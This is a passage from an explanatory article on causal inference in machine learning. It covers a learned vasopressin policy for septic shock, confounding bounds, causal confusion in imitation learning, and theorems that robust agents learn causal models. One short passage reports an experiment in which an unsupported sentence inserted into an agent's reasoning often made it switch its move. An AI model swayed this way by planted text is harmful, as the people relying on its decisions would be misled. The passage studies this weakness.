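| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours since onset of shock (median) | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose at that point, µg/kg/min (median) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Organ failure score at that point (median) | 9 | 7 |

The rule scored an estimated 31 reward points more than the doctors under weighted importance sampling, with a 95% interval from 15 to 52. The points are on the study's own scale and can't be converted into lives saved. Among the held-out Californian patients, the estimated gain was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129.

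For mortality, the team used a regression to compare hours when the doctors' action agreed with the rule and hours when it did not, reweighting to account for patients' recorded condition. Agreement was associated with lower mortality (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91) and roughly half the odds of needing kidney replacement therapy (odds ratio 0.47).

In 2,362 patients, the rule recommended vasopressin at some point and the doctors also gave it, but they started it in the recommended hour in only 338 cases (14%). The records therefore contain little direct evidence of how patients fare when the whole rule is followed, so the estimates rely on the statistical model.

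The mortality result also depended on design choices. With a discount factor of 0.95, the odds ratio was 0.91 and the interval included 1. The result was not statistically significant when the team used two-hour steps, or when they gave every part of the reward equal weight.

### What the records left out

Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, use OVISS as the worked example in a guide for clinicians. They praise its testing in outside hospitals but list several things missing from the records, including antibiotics, culture results and whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. Each of these could affect both treatment and survival. For example, a team that drains an abscess promptly may also be quick to add vasopressin, in which case its patients would do better whether or not the drug helped them.

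An E-value measures how strong such an omission would have to be. It is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden factor would need with both treatment and outcome, beyond everything recorded, to produce the observed association when the treatment does nothing. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1,

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

and for one below 1 the analyst first takes the inverse. OVISS reported an odds ratio. When an outcome is common, a standard approximation converts an odds ratio to a risk ratio by taking the square root, which gives √0.81 = 0.9. The inverse is 1.11, and the formula then gives 1.46, the figure in the study. The same steps applied to 0.91, the end of the interval nearest to no effect, give about 1.27.

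Late control of the infection could, in the worst case, account for the whole result if it was 1.46 times as common when treatment departed from the rule and raised the risk of death by a factor of 1.46. Murray and colleagues call the result's robustness moderate and say that relatively small unrecorded differences could matter. A delay in controlling an infection might well raise mortality that much. It's harder to say whether delays were that much more common when treatment departed from the rule, once the analysis had adjusted for how sick the patients were.

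The OVISS team also ran two falsification tests, which check for an effect where none should exist. In one, they tested whether agreement with the rule was linked to dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered time block, and found no significant link. This is weak reassurance, because late infection control would make patients more likely to die without affecting whether they died in an odd or even block.

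Murray and colleagues also criticize the reward, which subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 for a reduction in norepinephrine, so twenty reductions could offset one death. They object that the 14 measurements described only the current hour, so an improving patient and a worsening one could look identical. They also consider the simple rules that did worse than the learned one to be poor competitors. One of these rules took effect only when the norepinephrine dose exceeded 0.7 µg/kg/min, and they suggest 0.25 as a fairer comparison.

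They also find the benefit larger than earlier trials suggest. Pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs give a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. The gap is smaller than it looks because 0.81 is an odds ratio. The corresponding risk ratio is about 0.9, which lies inside that interval. The pooled trials also did not test when to start the drug, and Murray and colleagues point to subgroup analyses and observational studies that suggest timing matters.

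### Putting bounds on a policy's value

Another response to hidden confounding is to assume a limit on its strength and work out every value the policy could then have. A common assumption is that the hidden confounder can multiply or divide a patient's odds of treatment by at most Λ, compared with the odds for all patients who look the same in the records. If Λ is 1, there is no hidden confounding.

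In the hypothetical hospital with severity unrecorded, 290 of the 500 treated patients recovered, but we don't know how many of the 500 untreated patients would have recovered with treatment. Under the assumption, the share of patients who would not recover with treatment differs between the treated and the untreated by at most a factor of Λ, and so does the share who would recover. Of the treated, 42% did not recover. With Λ = 1.4, at least 42 / 1.4 = 30% of the untreated would not have recovered with treatment, so at most 70%, or 350 patients, would have. The recovery rate if everyone were treated would therefore be at most (290 + 350) / 1,000 = 0.64. Similar arithmetic gives the other figures.

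| Λ | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 1.4 | 0.50 to 0.64 | 0.64 to 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.44 to 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.36 to 0.74 | 0.44 to 0.81 |
| Correct value | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The doctors' own practice leads to 0.64. Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou proposed in 2018 to choose the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement over such a baseline, whatever the hidden factor does within the limit. If Λ is above 1.4, neither blanket policy is sure to beat the doctors, so a cautious analyst would keep their practice. An analyst who set Λ at 1.2 would recommend treating no one, but the guarantee would not hold, because severity changes the odds of treatment by a factor of 4 in this hospital. Analysts cannot determine that number from the data, although they sometimes get a rough idea of it by checking how much the recorded factors shift the odds.

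For one-off decisions, Hess and colleagues derived in 2025 the narrowest bounds that the assumption allows and an efficient way to estimate them. Useful bounds are much harder to obtain for a series of decisions, because errors in the weights multiply. If a hidden factor could make each hour's weight wrong by 10%, it could make the product over 24 hours wrong by a factor of nearly 10. Hongseok Namkoong and colleagues showed in 2020 that even slight confounding at every step can make the bounds useless, but that they are informative if the hidden factor influences only one decision. That assumption is doubtful for septic shock, because an uncontrolled infection can influence doctors' decisions for days. The three checks on confounding that Kalimouttou and colleagues describe do not include bounds of this kind.

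### Replaying one patient under another policy

Average results can hide a policy's mistakes. To let doctors examine individual cases, Oberst and Sontag devised a way to estimate what would have happened to a particular patient under the learned policy. Hospital records alone are not enough to answer this third-level question, even if they include every confounder.

Their example has four possible outcomes, labelled A to D here. Suppose a patient received the first action, and outcome B followed.

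| Outcome | Probability under the action taken | Under the alternative | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 0% | 0 |
| B | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| C | 30% | 25% | 0.83 |
| D | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |

One way to generate these outcomes is to lay the four probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, draw a number in that range, and take the outcome whose interval it falls in. Outcome B means that the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative, the same number leads to C if the order is A, B, C, D, but to D if the order is A, B, D, C. No experiment could show which order is right.

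The first answer is odd because it moves the patient from B to C, even though the alternative action makes C less likely and leaves B as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule this out with an assumption called counterfactual stability. Under this assumption, a patient who had one outcome could have had another only if the change of action multiplied the second outcome's probability by a larger factor than the first's. This excludes A and C for our patient, but B and D can still have any probabilities that add up to 1.

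The Gumbel-max model adds a more specific assumption that gives a single answer. It scores each outcome by adding a random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of the outcome's probability, and the outcome with the highest score occurs. To estimate what would have happened to a patient under another action, one draws random numbers consistent with what did happen, then recomputes the scores with the same numbers and the other action's probabilities. For this patient, the model gives a 77% chance of B and a 23% chance of D. A different mechanism could fit the same data and satisfy counterfactual stability but give other figures, so the 77% depends on the choice of the Gumbel-max model.

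With only two outcomes, counterfactual stability reduces to an assumption from the first section, that a treatment which helps on average never hurts anyone.

Oberst and Sontag tried the method on a simple simulator of sepsis with four vital signs and three treatments. Simulated doctors treated 1,000 patients, knowing everything about them and choosing at random 5% of the time. Oberst and Sontag then removed blood glucose and diabetes from the records and learned a policy from what was left. The learned policy scored higher than the doctors' policy under weighted importance sampling, but it was actually much worse.

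Replaying the patients produced an equally optimistic average because it used the same incomplete records. But it also identified the 10% of cases in which a patient had died and would supposedly have lived under the learned policy. In one of these, the full chart showed that the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. A reviewer can catch such an error only with information the model lacked. In OVISS, that would mean getting information about antibiotics and infection control from outside the data the team used.

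### Randomised trials of earlier vasopressin

Randomised trials avoid hidden confounding, and one of them, VASSPR, tested starting vasopressin earlier. It ran in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho between February 2024 and July 2025. Each hospital switched every month between advising doctors to start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine and advising them to wait until it reached 0.4.

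The results appeared in JAMA in October 2026. HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) reports that, among 3,959 patients, 31.8% of those in the early-strategy group and 33.0% of those in the late-strategy group died within 28 days. Europa Press' *Sepsis* reports that the difference was not significant and that heart-related shock was slightly more common with early treatment.

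VASSPR tested the general advice to start vasopressin sooner, over a range of doses similar to that in OVISS, but it did not test the OVISS rule itself, which also depends on time, lactate and organ failure. Among the patients most likely to be affected by the choice of strategy, the median dose before vasopressin was 0.14 under the early strategy and 0.34 under the late one, compared with 0.20 for the OVISS rule and 0.37 for the doctors in the OVISS records.

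An odds ratio of 0.81 would lower the late group's mortality from 33.0% to about 28.5%, a drop of 4.5 points. The observed drop was 1.2 points, with a 95% interval of about 3 points either side, based on a rough calculation that ignores the grouping of patients by hospital. The early strategy as a whole is therefore unlikely to have a benefit as large as the OVISS figure. The drug itself could still have a larger effect, because doctors were free to ignore the advice. In the group most likely to be affected, 68% received vasopressin under the early strategy and 43% under the late one, a much smaller difference than between the 87% and 31% in OVISS.

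Another, smaller trial, CASPER-Pilot (registry number NCT06709573), uses alerts in the electronic record to prompt doctors at the Cleveland Clinic to start vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose is either 10 to 20 or 20 to 35 micrograms per minute (ClinicalTrialsFinder, *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock*). It is a feasibility pilot (FindATrial, *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*) and was still recruiting in June 2026. It could show whether alerts get doctors to start vasopressin at different norepinephrine doses, but with a planned 300 patients, even a ten-point difference in mortality could be chance. The NoVa trial in Brazil plans to enrol 2,800 patients and compares giving vasopressin immediately with giving norepinephrine first and vasopressin later (FindATrial, *Comparing early vasopressin to norepinephrine for treating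 septic shock*).

None of these trials assigns patients to the learned rule. Testing whether the rule picks the right patients and the right hour would take a trial in which only some doctors see its recommendations. Kalimouttou and colleagues say that randomised trials should come before any bedside use.

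## Imitating a driver: when a learner copies the wrong cue

Off-policy evaluation needs a reward to score each outcome, and for many tasks nobody has one. No formula captures good driving, for example, but there are many recordings of good drivers. Imitation learning trains a policy on such recordings. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, is ordinary prediction. The program learns to predict the expert's action from what the recording shows, and on the road it takes the action it predicts. It can drive badly even if it predicts the expert's actions very well.

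### A light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two models trained to imitate a human driver. One gets a camera image of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other gets the same image with the dashboard masked. Both predict the human driver's actions well, but only the model with the masked dashboard drives well. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the other model has learned to brake when the light is on. This mistake, treating an effect of the expert's action as its cause, is called causal confusion.

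A policy can copy the wrong cue and still predict the driver's actions accurately. Suppose a pedestrian is in the road half the time, and whether one is there changes from one moment to the next only 5% of the time. The driver brakes exactly when there is a pedestrian, and the light shows whether the driver was braking a moment ago. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on predicts 95% of the driver's actions correctly. But if it takes over a car with the light off, it doesn't brake, so the light stays off and the policy never brakes, even when a pedestrian is in the road.

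De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where nobody had deliberately added a cue. Policies given the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than policies without it. But when driving in the game, the policies given the path covered about half the distance, needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely.

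To find the right inputs, de Haan and colleagues start with n separate input variables, each of which may or may not influence the expert. That gives 2ⁿ candidate causal graphs. They train a single network on all of them by blanking out a random selection of inputs at each training step and telling the network which ones are missing. The trained network then provides a separate policy for every possible selection.

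The demonstrations aren't enough to determine which selection of inputs is right, so the next step is to intervene. In one version, the program runs an episode with one selection and records the total reward. A regression then estimates how much each input helps or hurts, and these estimates guide the selection for the next episode. This avoids trying every possible selection, of which there are over a billion with 30 inputs. In the other version, an expert says what they would do in the situations where the candidate policies' actions differ most.

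De Haan and colleagues tested cloning on two simulated control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and on the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They added the previous action to the inputs of each, showing it in the games as a symbol on the screen. With this cue, cloning either failed completely or needed many more demonstrations to do as well as it did without it. In Pong, the clone with the cue predicted held-out demonstrations better than the clone without it, but played worse.

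Trial episodes restored most of the lost performance. On MountainCar and Hopper, the method found the correct inputs within tens of episodes. On Hopper, GAIL, which trains an imitator until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well. Expert queries were ineffective on the Atari games but worked on MountainCar and Hopper, where the method needed far fewer of them than DAgger, a standard method in which the expert labels the situations that the learner gets into.

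The version with trial episodes did best, but it requires a reward for each episode, and imitation learning is supposed to work without rewards. Both versions also need inputs that separate the relevant factors. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's inputs together, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial episodes and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

### Is it confounding or a shortage of data?

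*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) denies that this failure is causal. The paper found no confounding in de Haan's tasks, because the learner can observe every relevant variable. With unlimited data covering every situation and a flexible enough model, plain cloning would learn the right policy. In the pedestrian example, one record in forty shows a pedestrian ahead while the light is off, and in these records the driver always brakes. With enough of them, the clone would learn to watch the road.

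Spencer and colleagues blame covariate shift, a mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the learner's own actions lead to. One mistake takes the learner somewhere the expert rarely went, where it is more likely to make another. A clone that errs once in 1,000 decisions would make about one mistake over a 1,000-step drive if one error didn't lead to others, but in the worst case errors compound until nearly every step is wrong. Spencer and colleagues also found that plain cloning does very well on the benchmarks researchers commonly used, so success there is weak evidence that a remedy works.

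They seem to be right about the dashboard light. But the records that would help are rare, and an engineer who knew which ones to collect could just as well cover the light. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses such knowledge by treating the previous action as the misleading cue, which allows a simpler remedy that needs no trial episodes. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues need only the freedom to choose the starting state, and they prove that under certain assumptions their method never discards an input that the expert uses.

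### The tail light that the drone missed

Spencer and colleagues agree that an unobserved confounder would cause failure even with unlimited data. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022; first appeared in 2020) gives an example in which drones film a highway from above. The footage shows each car's position and speed but not the tail light of the car in front, which drivers also react to.

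In their simplest model, every variable is 0 or 1. The right action depends on the traffic and the light together, and the light is equally likely to be on or off whatever the traffic. The human driver sees both and is always right. A clone that sees only the traffic, and perfectly reproduces how often drivers take each action in each kind of traffic, is right half the time. No policy based on the traffic alone can do better.

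Zhang and colleagues work out when imitation can still match the expert. Write X for the action and Y for the outcome, which the learner never sees. Delete the arrows that leave X in the causal graph, so that the only remaining connections between X and Y run through the expert's reasons for acting. Then look for a set of variables **Z** that the imitator can observe before acting and that blocks all these connections:

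X ⊥ Y | **Z** (in the graph without the arrows out of X)

If such a set exists, an imitator that copies P(x | **z**) gets the same distribution of outcomes as the expert in every model compatible with the graph. If none exists, the graph alone cannot guarantee a match. The tail light example has no such set because the clone cannot see the light, which affects both the driver's action and how well that action turns out. If the light affected only the driver's action, cloning from position and speed would work.

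An extra input can also break a policy that would otherwise work. Suppose the car ahead has its tail light on half the time, and the road is wet half the time, independently of the light. The driver brakes whenever the light is on and skids if the road is also wet, so the driver skids a quarter of the time. A car in the next lane brakes only when the light is on and the road is wet. The imitator sees neither the light nor the road surface. If it ignores the other car and brakes at random half the time, it also skids a quarter of the time.

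When the clone can also use the other car as a cue, it brakes whenever that car brakes, because the expert always does. This happens in a quarter of all cases, and the clone skids in every one of them. In the other three quarters, the expert brakes a third of the time and the road is wet a third of the time. The clone brakes as often as the expert but regardless of the road, so it skids in one ninth of these cases. Its overall skid rate is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/9 = 1/3. The clone now predicts the expert better than before but skids more often, and more data would not change that.

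Zhang and colleagues ran a test with this structure using highway trajectories. They measured how much each clone's distribution of outcomes differed from the expert's by summing the absolute differences in probability. The total was 0.2937 for the clone that used the neighbouring car's braking and 0.0018 for the clone that left it out.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) reports the largest test so far. In one task, a simulated ant robot crosses a maze. The expert knows which way the robot faces, while the imitator has only a compass that a hidden wind disturbs. The compass predicts the expert's turns during training, but the wind changes at deployment. Methods that used every input almost never succeeded. Two new methods follow the graphical condition and leave out the compass. They averaged about 90% of the expert's success rate across the tasks.

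Correct inputs alone were not enough. Plain cloning with the same restricted inputs reached 89% of the expert's performance in a medium maze and 71% in a large one, but only 31% in a longer task with a humanoid robot, as its errors compounded in the way Spencer and colleagues describe. Tagor and colleagues also built the confounding into the tasks, and their methods assume that the user knows the causal graph. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) addresses cases where some disturbances are hidden from the expert too.

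### A model that takes its own guesses as evidence

A sequence model predicts the next item in a series from everything before it, as a language model does with words. If it is trained on records of an expert's actions and their results, it can act by generating the actions itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this goes wrong when the expert had information that the model lacks.

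Their example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. Write θ for the box with the prize, which is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The expert knows θ and always opens the right box. A model trained on these records learns that experts open each box half the time and always find a prize. Suppose it now has to choose without knowing θ, and picks box 1 at random. If it conditions on this choice as it would on an expert's, it gets

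P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1, and so P(prize | a = 1) = 1

It would have been just as certain about box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The choice was really an intervention, so it leaves the odds on θ where they were:

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) × 1 + P(θ = 2) × 0 = 1/2

The error persists even when results come back. Ortega and colleagues simulate five slot machines, of which the best pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The two ways of updating on an action a and its result o are

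conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Suppose the model plays machine 3 and loses. The loss is three times as likely if machine 3 is not the best, so it should lower the probability that it is the best from 20% to about 8%. But an expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best. A model that treats its own play as an expert's therefore raises the probability to 33%, and each further loss on machine 3 doubles the odds again.

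Ortega and colleagues show three runs of the conditioning model. In two of them it settled on a wrong machine, and in one of those two it played that machine 19 times out of 20. The intervening model found the best machine by the end of all three of its runs. The corrected rule is equivalent to Thompson sampling. Ordinary reinforcement learning programs avoid the error because they don't model their own actions as choices made by someone who might know more.

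The problem can be fixed during training by letting the model act, then asking the expert what they would have done at that point and scoring the model's prediction against the answer. The model's own action stays in the history, so the model learns how much evidence such actions provide. This requires an expert who is available during training. Ortega and colleagues describe learning the same thing from recorded demonstrations alone as an open problem.

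*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a related failure. If most people in the training data play badly and usually follow a good opening move with mistakes, that move will predict a bad result. A model asked for actions that lead to success will then avoid the move, even though a competent player would make it.

### Language models and their own mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models respond to their own errors. Given a list of words with number values, the models had to add one word's value to a running total each turn. The researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. They scored only the latest addition, so a wrong total from earlier turns did not count against the model.

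The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Even models with over 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect after an error-free history, got worse as errors were added. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing old turns from the history also helped, but telling the models to check the answers did not fully solve the problem.

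Sinha and colleagues explain the effect as the model producing the most likely continuation of its context. They do not mention causal models, but the effect resembles self-delusion. In human text, a page of wrong sums is evidence of a careless writer, who will probably get the next one wrong too, but errors planted by researchers are not evidence of how well the model can add.

Reasoning before answering does not remove every version of the problem. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added a sentence to an agent's unfinished reasoning, saying that it should double-check and that its second-choice move was correct. The sentence contained no new information about the task. When the agent had put less than 70% probability on its intended move, it switched every time. Even at 95% or more, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A comparison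 with neutral sentences of similar form indicated that the added sentence's content was mainly responsible for the switches. Some deference to earlier reasoning is reasonable, since a model is supposed to use it, but here an unsupported assertion was often enough to change the agent's move.

### Whether more data are enough

Open X-Embodiment combines many smaller datasets into a collection of over a million robot demonstrations. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three instead picked up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection. Each dataset has its own tasks and surroundings, so a policy can guess the task from the background without using the instruction. Reward models that learn surface cues have a similar fault.

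Xing and colleagues calculate how strong this correlation is for two equally large datasets that share no tasks and no camera views, with the two varying independently inside each. On a scale from 0 to 1, it is

4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of tasks and views within each dataset, measured in bits. With one task and one view in each, C is 0 and the view gives the task away completely. With four equally common tasks and four equally common views in each, C is 8 and the correlation falls to 1/3. More episodes of the same kind leave it unchanged. If the two datasets fully overlap, it disappears.

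They checked this on a real robot arm with π0, a policy pretrained on large robot datasets. After further training in which each instruction came with its own camera position, π0 succeeded only 20% of the time when they swapped the positions. Success rose to 75% when they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, and to 55% when they instead generated artificial images from the other camera's position. In a simulated test with another model, success fell to zero when they increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoints.

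Varied data can stop a learner from copying the wrong cue, even if the program has no causal model, as long as the irrelevant factor varies independently of the task. The causal knowledge then comes from the people collecting the data, who have to know, for example, that the camera position shouldn't matter and film each task from several positions.

This only works for factors that appear in the recordings. More drone footage would show more traffic but still no tail lights. Ortega and colleagues argue that even a set of demonstrations containing every possible sequence of actions and results would not remove the bias if the expert acted on something the learner can't see. In the highway example, the simplest remedy would be to mount a camera on the car.

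## Theorems that robust agents must have learned a causal model

The robot policy π0 handled a moved camera better once people had filmed the tasks from several positions, although nobody gave it a causal graph. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that a program that can handle enough changes of this kind must have learned causal knowledge, however it was trained. For the proof to apply, the program has to handle a very wide range of changes.

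### Shifts as interventions

Richens and Everitt describe the task with a causal influence diagram, a causal graph in which one node is the agent's decision, another is its utility, and the rest make up the environment. The agent sees some of the environment's variables before deciding, and its utility depends on both the decision and the environment. The causal model is a causal Bayesian network, which gives each variable a table of probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values. A structural causal model would use a function instead of each table. The probability tables are enough to predict the effects of interventions but not to answer counterfactual questions.

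A distribution shift is a change in the environment between training and use. Richens and Everitt treat it as an intervention that alters a variable by a fixed rule, regardless of the other variables' values. The rule might set the variable to a constant, add 2 to it, or swap yes and no. A shift can also be a mixture, in which one intervention happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent knows which shift has occurred but cannot retrain. An agent that isn't told the shift has a harder task, so it needs at least as much knowledge.

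The theorem needs a limit δ on the agent's regret, measured here in expected utility, that holds for every shift σ:

E[U | best policy, σ] − E[U | agent's policy, σ] ≤ δ

If δ is 0, the agent's policies under all these shifts determine the causal graph and the probability tables for every variable that influences the utility, directly or indirectly. If δ is small but positive, they determine an approximation that may omit weak arrows and whose error grows in proportion to δ. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to compute policies with low regret.

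### Reading a probability off a bet

Suppose an agent bets every night on whether a road will be icy in the morning, and scores one point for each correct bet. A gritting lorry goes out on half of all nights, on a fixed rota. The road is icy after 70% of nights without the lorry and 10% of nights with it. (The two percentages come from a worked example in Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*.) The agent sees neither the lorry nor the road before it bets. An observer knows the scoring rule and the two variables, but not the probabilities or which variable affects the other.

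The observer tells the agent about a shift. With probability q, someone will keep the lorry in its depot, and with probability 1 − q, someone will clear the road of ice. Write p for the chance of ice when someone keeps the lorry in. The two bets then win with these probabilities:

ice: qp

clear road: q(1 − p) + (1 − q) = 1 − qp

At q = 0 the agent bets on a clear road, and at q = 1 it bets on ice. It switches when the two bets are equally good, which is when p = 1/(2q). The observer varies q, finds that the agent switches at q = 5/7, and concludes that p is 0.7.

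The observer then tries a second shift, in which someone sends the lorry out with probability q and otherwise ices the road. The agent now switches at q = 5/9, which implies that the road is clear 90% of the time when someone sends the lorry out. The chance of ice is 70% when the lorry is forced to stay in and 10% when it is forced to go out, so the arrow runs from the lorry to the ice.

The same nightly records could have come from a world in which the arrow runs the other way and drivers mostly stay at home when they see ice. The road would then be icy 40% of the time whether someone kept the lorry in or sent it out. An optimal agent would bet on a clear road in both cases, and if the observer mixed either intervention with icing the road, the agent would switch its bet at q = 5/6. The observer could therefore use the agent's bets to tell the two worlds apart.

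An observer can infer p less precisely from an agent with some regret. If the agent may lose up to 0.05 points per bet on average, it can switch anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, and the observer can only tell that p is between 0.67 and 0.74.

In larger graphs, the procedure works backwards from the utility. Once the observer has the tables for the nearest variables, it can use them to work out how a variable one step further back would affect the agent's choice. Richens and Everitt tested this on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables, and measured how the errors in the recovered graph and probabilities varied with regret. They find it surprising that a record of one agent's choices contains every causal relation among variables that the agent may never observe.

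### What the theorem assumes

The agent has to do well after interventions on every relevant variable, including hidden ones. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had some treatment, and who must sort them by risk without experimenting on them. To do this well across a wide range of treatments, the doctor must know how each one affects the underlying diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms.

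The model also has to include all common causes, and the best decision has to depend on the environment. The theorem holds for almost all models, in the same sense as the causal hierarchy theorem. One exception is a variable that changes the spread of an outcome but not its average. An agent that maximises average utility can ignore such a variable, so the variable's effect can't be inferred from the agent's choices. The framework doesn't cover some shifts, such as a change in which cases get into the data.

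The most restrictive assumption is that the agent's decision does not affect any variable that influences its utility. Betting on ice satisfies this assumption, but salting the road and most reinforcement learning do not. Richens and Everitt expected that the assumption could be dropped, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved the result without it in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. However, their workshop version also requires the observer to already have the probability tables of the variables that the decision directly affects. They also give conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the whole model and find the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

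The theorem implies that if a training method reliably produced agents with low regret under every shift, anyone could run it and recover the causal graph from the resulting agent. So the graph must have been identifiable from the training data and the method's built-in assumptions. For example, a million nights of records about lorries and ice don't determine the direction of the arrow between them, so no method can use those records to train an agent that is sure to bet well when someone keeps the lorry in. Known results about when data reveal causal direction therefore also imply limits on how robust a trained system can be.

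### Agents that pursue long goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the agent's goal instead of its environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which state it is in and can reach any state from any other. The transition probabilities between states are fixed, and a world model here means an estimate of them.

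A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

To find the probability p that action a in state s leads to state s′, the recovery algorithm gives the agent a goal with two alternatives. In both, the agent must return to s a set number of times and take action a each time. The first alternative requires s′ to follow at most r times, and the second requires it to follow more than r times. The agent must commit to one alternative, and its first action shows which.

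Suppose p is 0.3 and there are ten trials. With r = 2, "at most 2" has a 38% chance of success and "more than 2" has a 62% chance, so an optimal agent commits to "more than 2". With r = 3, "at most 3" has a 65% chance, so the agent commits to that instead. The observer can infer from this switch that p is between about 0.26 and 0.35. With 100 trials, the agent would switch at r = 30, which narrows the range to between 0.296 and 0.306.

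For an imperfect agent, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With p = 0.3 and a failure rate δ of 0.1, the limit on the error is about 0.10 at depth 50 and 0.03 at depth 500. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 still has to encode p to within about 0.09 if its goals reach depth 500. But for a rare event with p = 0.001, the first agent's limit at depth 50 is nearly seven times p, so the agent may encode almost nothing about that transition. An agent whose goals depend only on the immediate result of its next action need not encode any probabilities, because it only has to choose the best action.

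Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour and made them more capable by giving them longer records. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's premise, so its guarantee did not apply. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly as 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents could manage. This is encouraging because real agents are also likely to fail at some goals, but the test environment was very small.

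### Why this says less about causes

Transition probabilities contain some causal knowledge. They describe what follows when the agent acts. For an agent that sees the full state, these are the effects of interventions, as Schulte and Poupart argued. But transition probabilities do not always determine how variables within one state affect each other.

In the road example, let the state record whether the lorry went out and whether the road was icy. Each morning there is a 35% chance of ice and no lorry, 5% of ice and a lorry, 15% of a clear road and no lorry, and 45% of a clear road and a lorry. An agent can plan for any sequence of goals with these four numbers, without knowing whether the lorry prevents ice or ice keeps the lorry at home. The difference matters only if someone interferes with the lorry. If they keep it at home, the chance of ice is 70% if the lorry prevents ice, but still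 40% if ice was what kept the lorry at home.

Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals. A system can therefore follow many different instructions and still fail when its environment starts to work differently.

### Randomness, hidden states and uneven skill

The 2025 theorem covers only deterministic agents that observe the full state of their environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both restrictions, provided that the failure rate is below one half. This condition is needed because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two halves of every either-or goal is already at least half as successful as the best agent, but nothing can be learned from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals with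 only two alternatives are enough, such as getting s′ several times in a row or failing to get it several times in a row.

The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that after its first choice the agent can do no better than wander at random until it has met the conditions, and that it may succeed without noticing. The agent only needs to know which half of the goal is more likely, and it faces no penalty for taking a long time. If the goals were about what the agent observes instead of the true state, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world.

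*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves "selection theorems", which derive an agent's internal structure from how well it performs. The theorems assume only that the agent has low average regret over a set of tasks, each of which amounts to a bet on what will happen. If an event has an 80% chance, an agent that bets against it a tenth of the time loses 7.5% of its achievable success. Low average regret therefore limits how often an agent can take the wrong side of a clear-cut bet. When two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, the agent's memory has to distinguish them.

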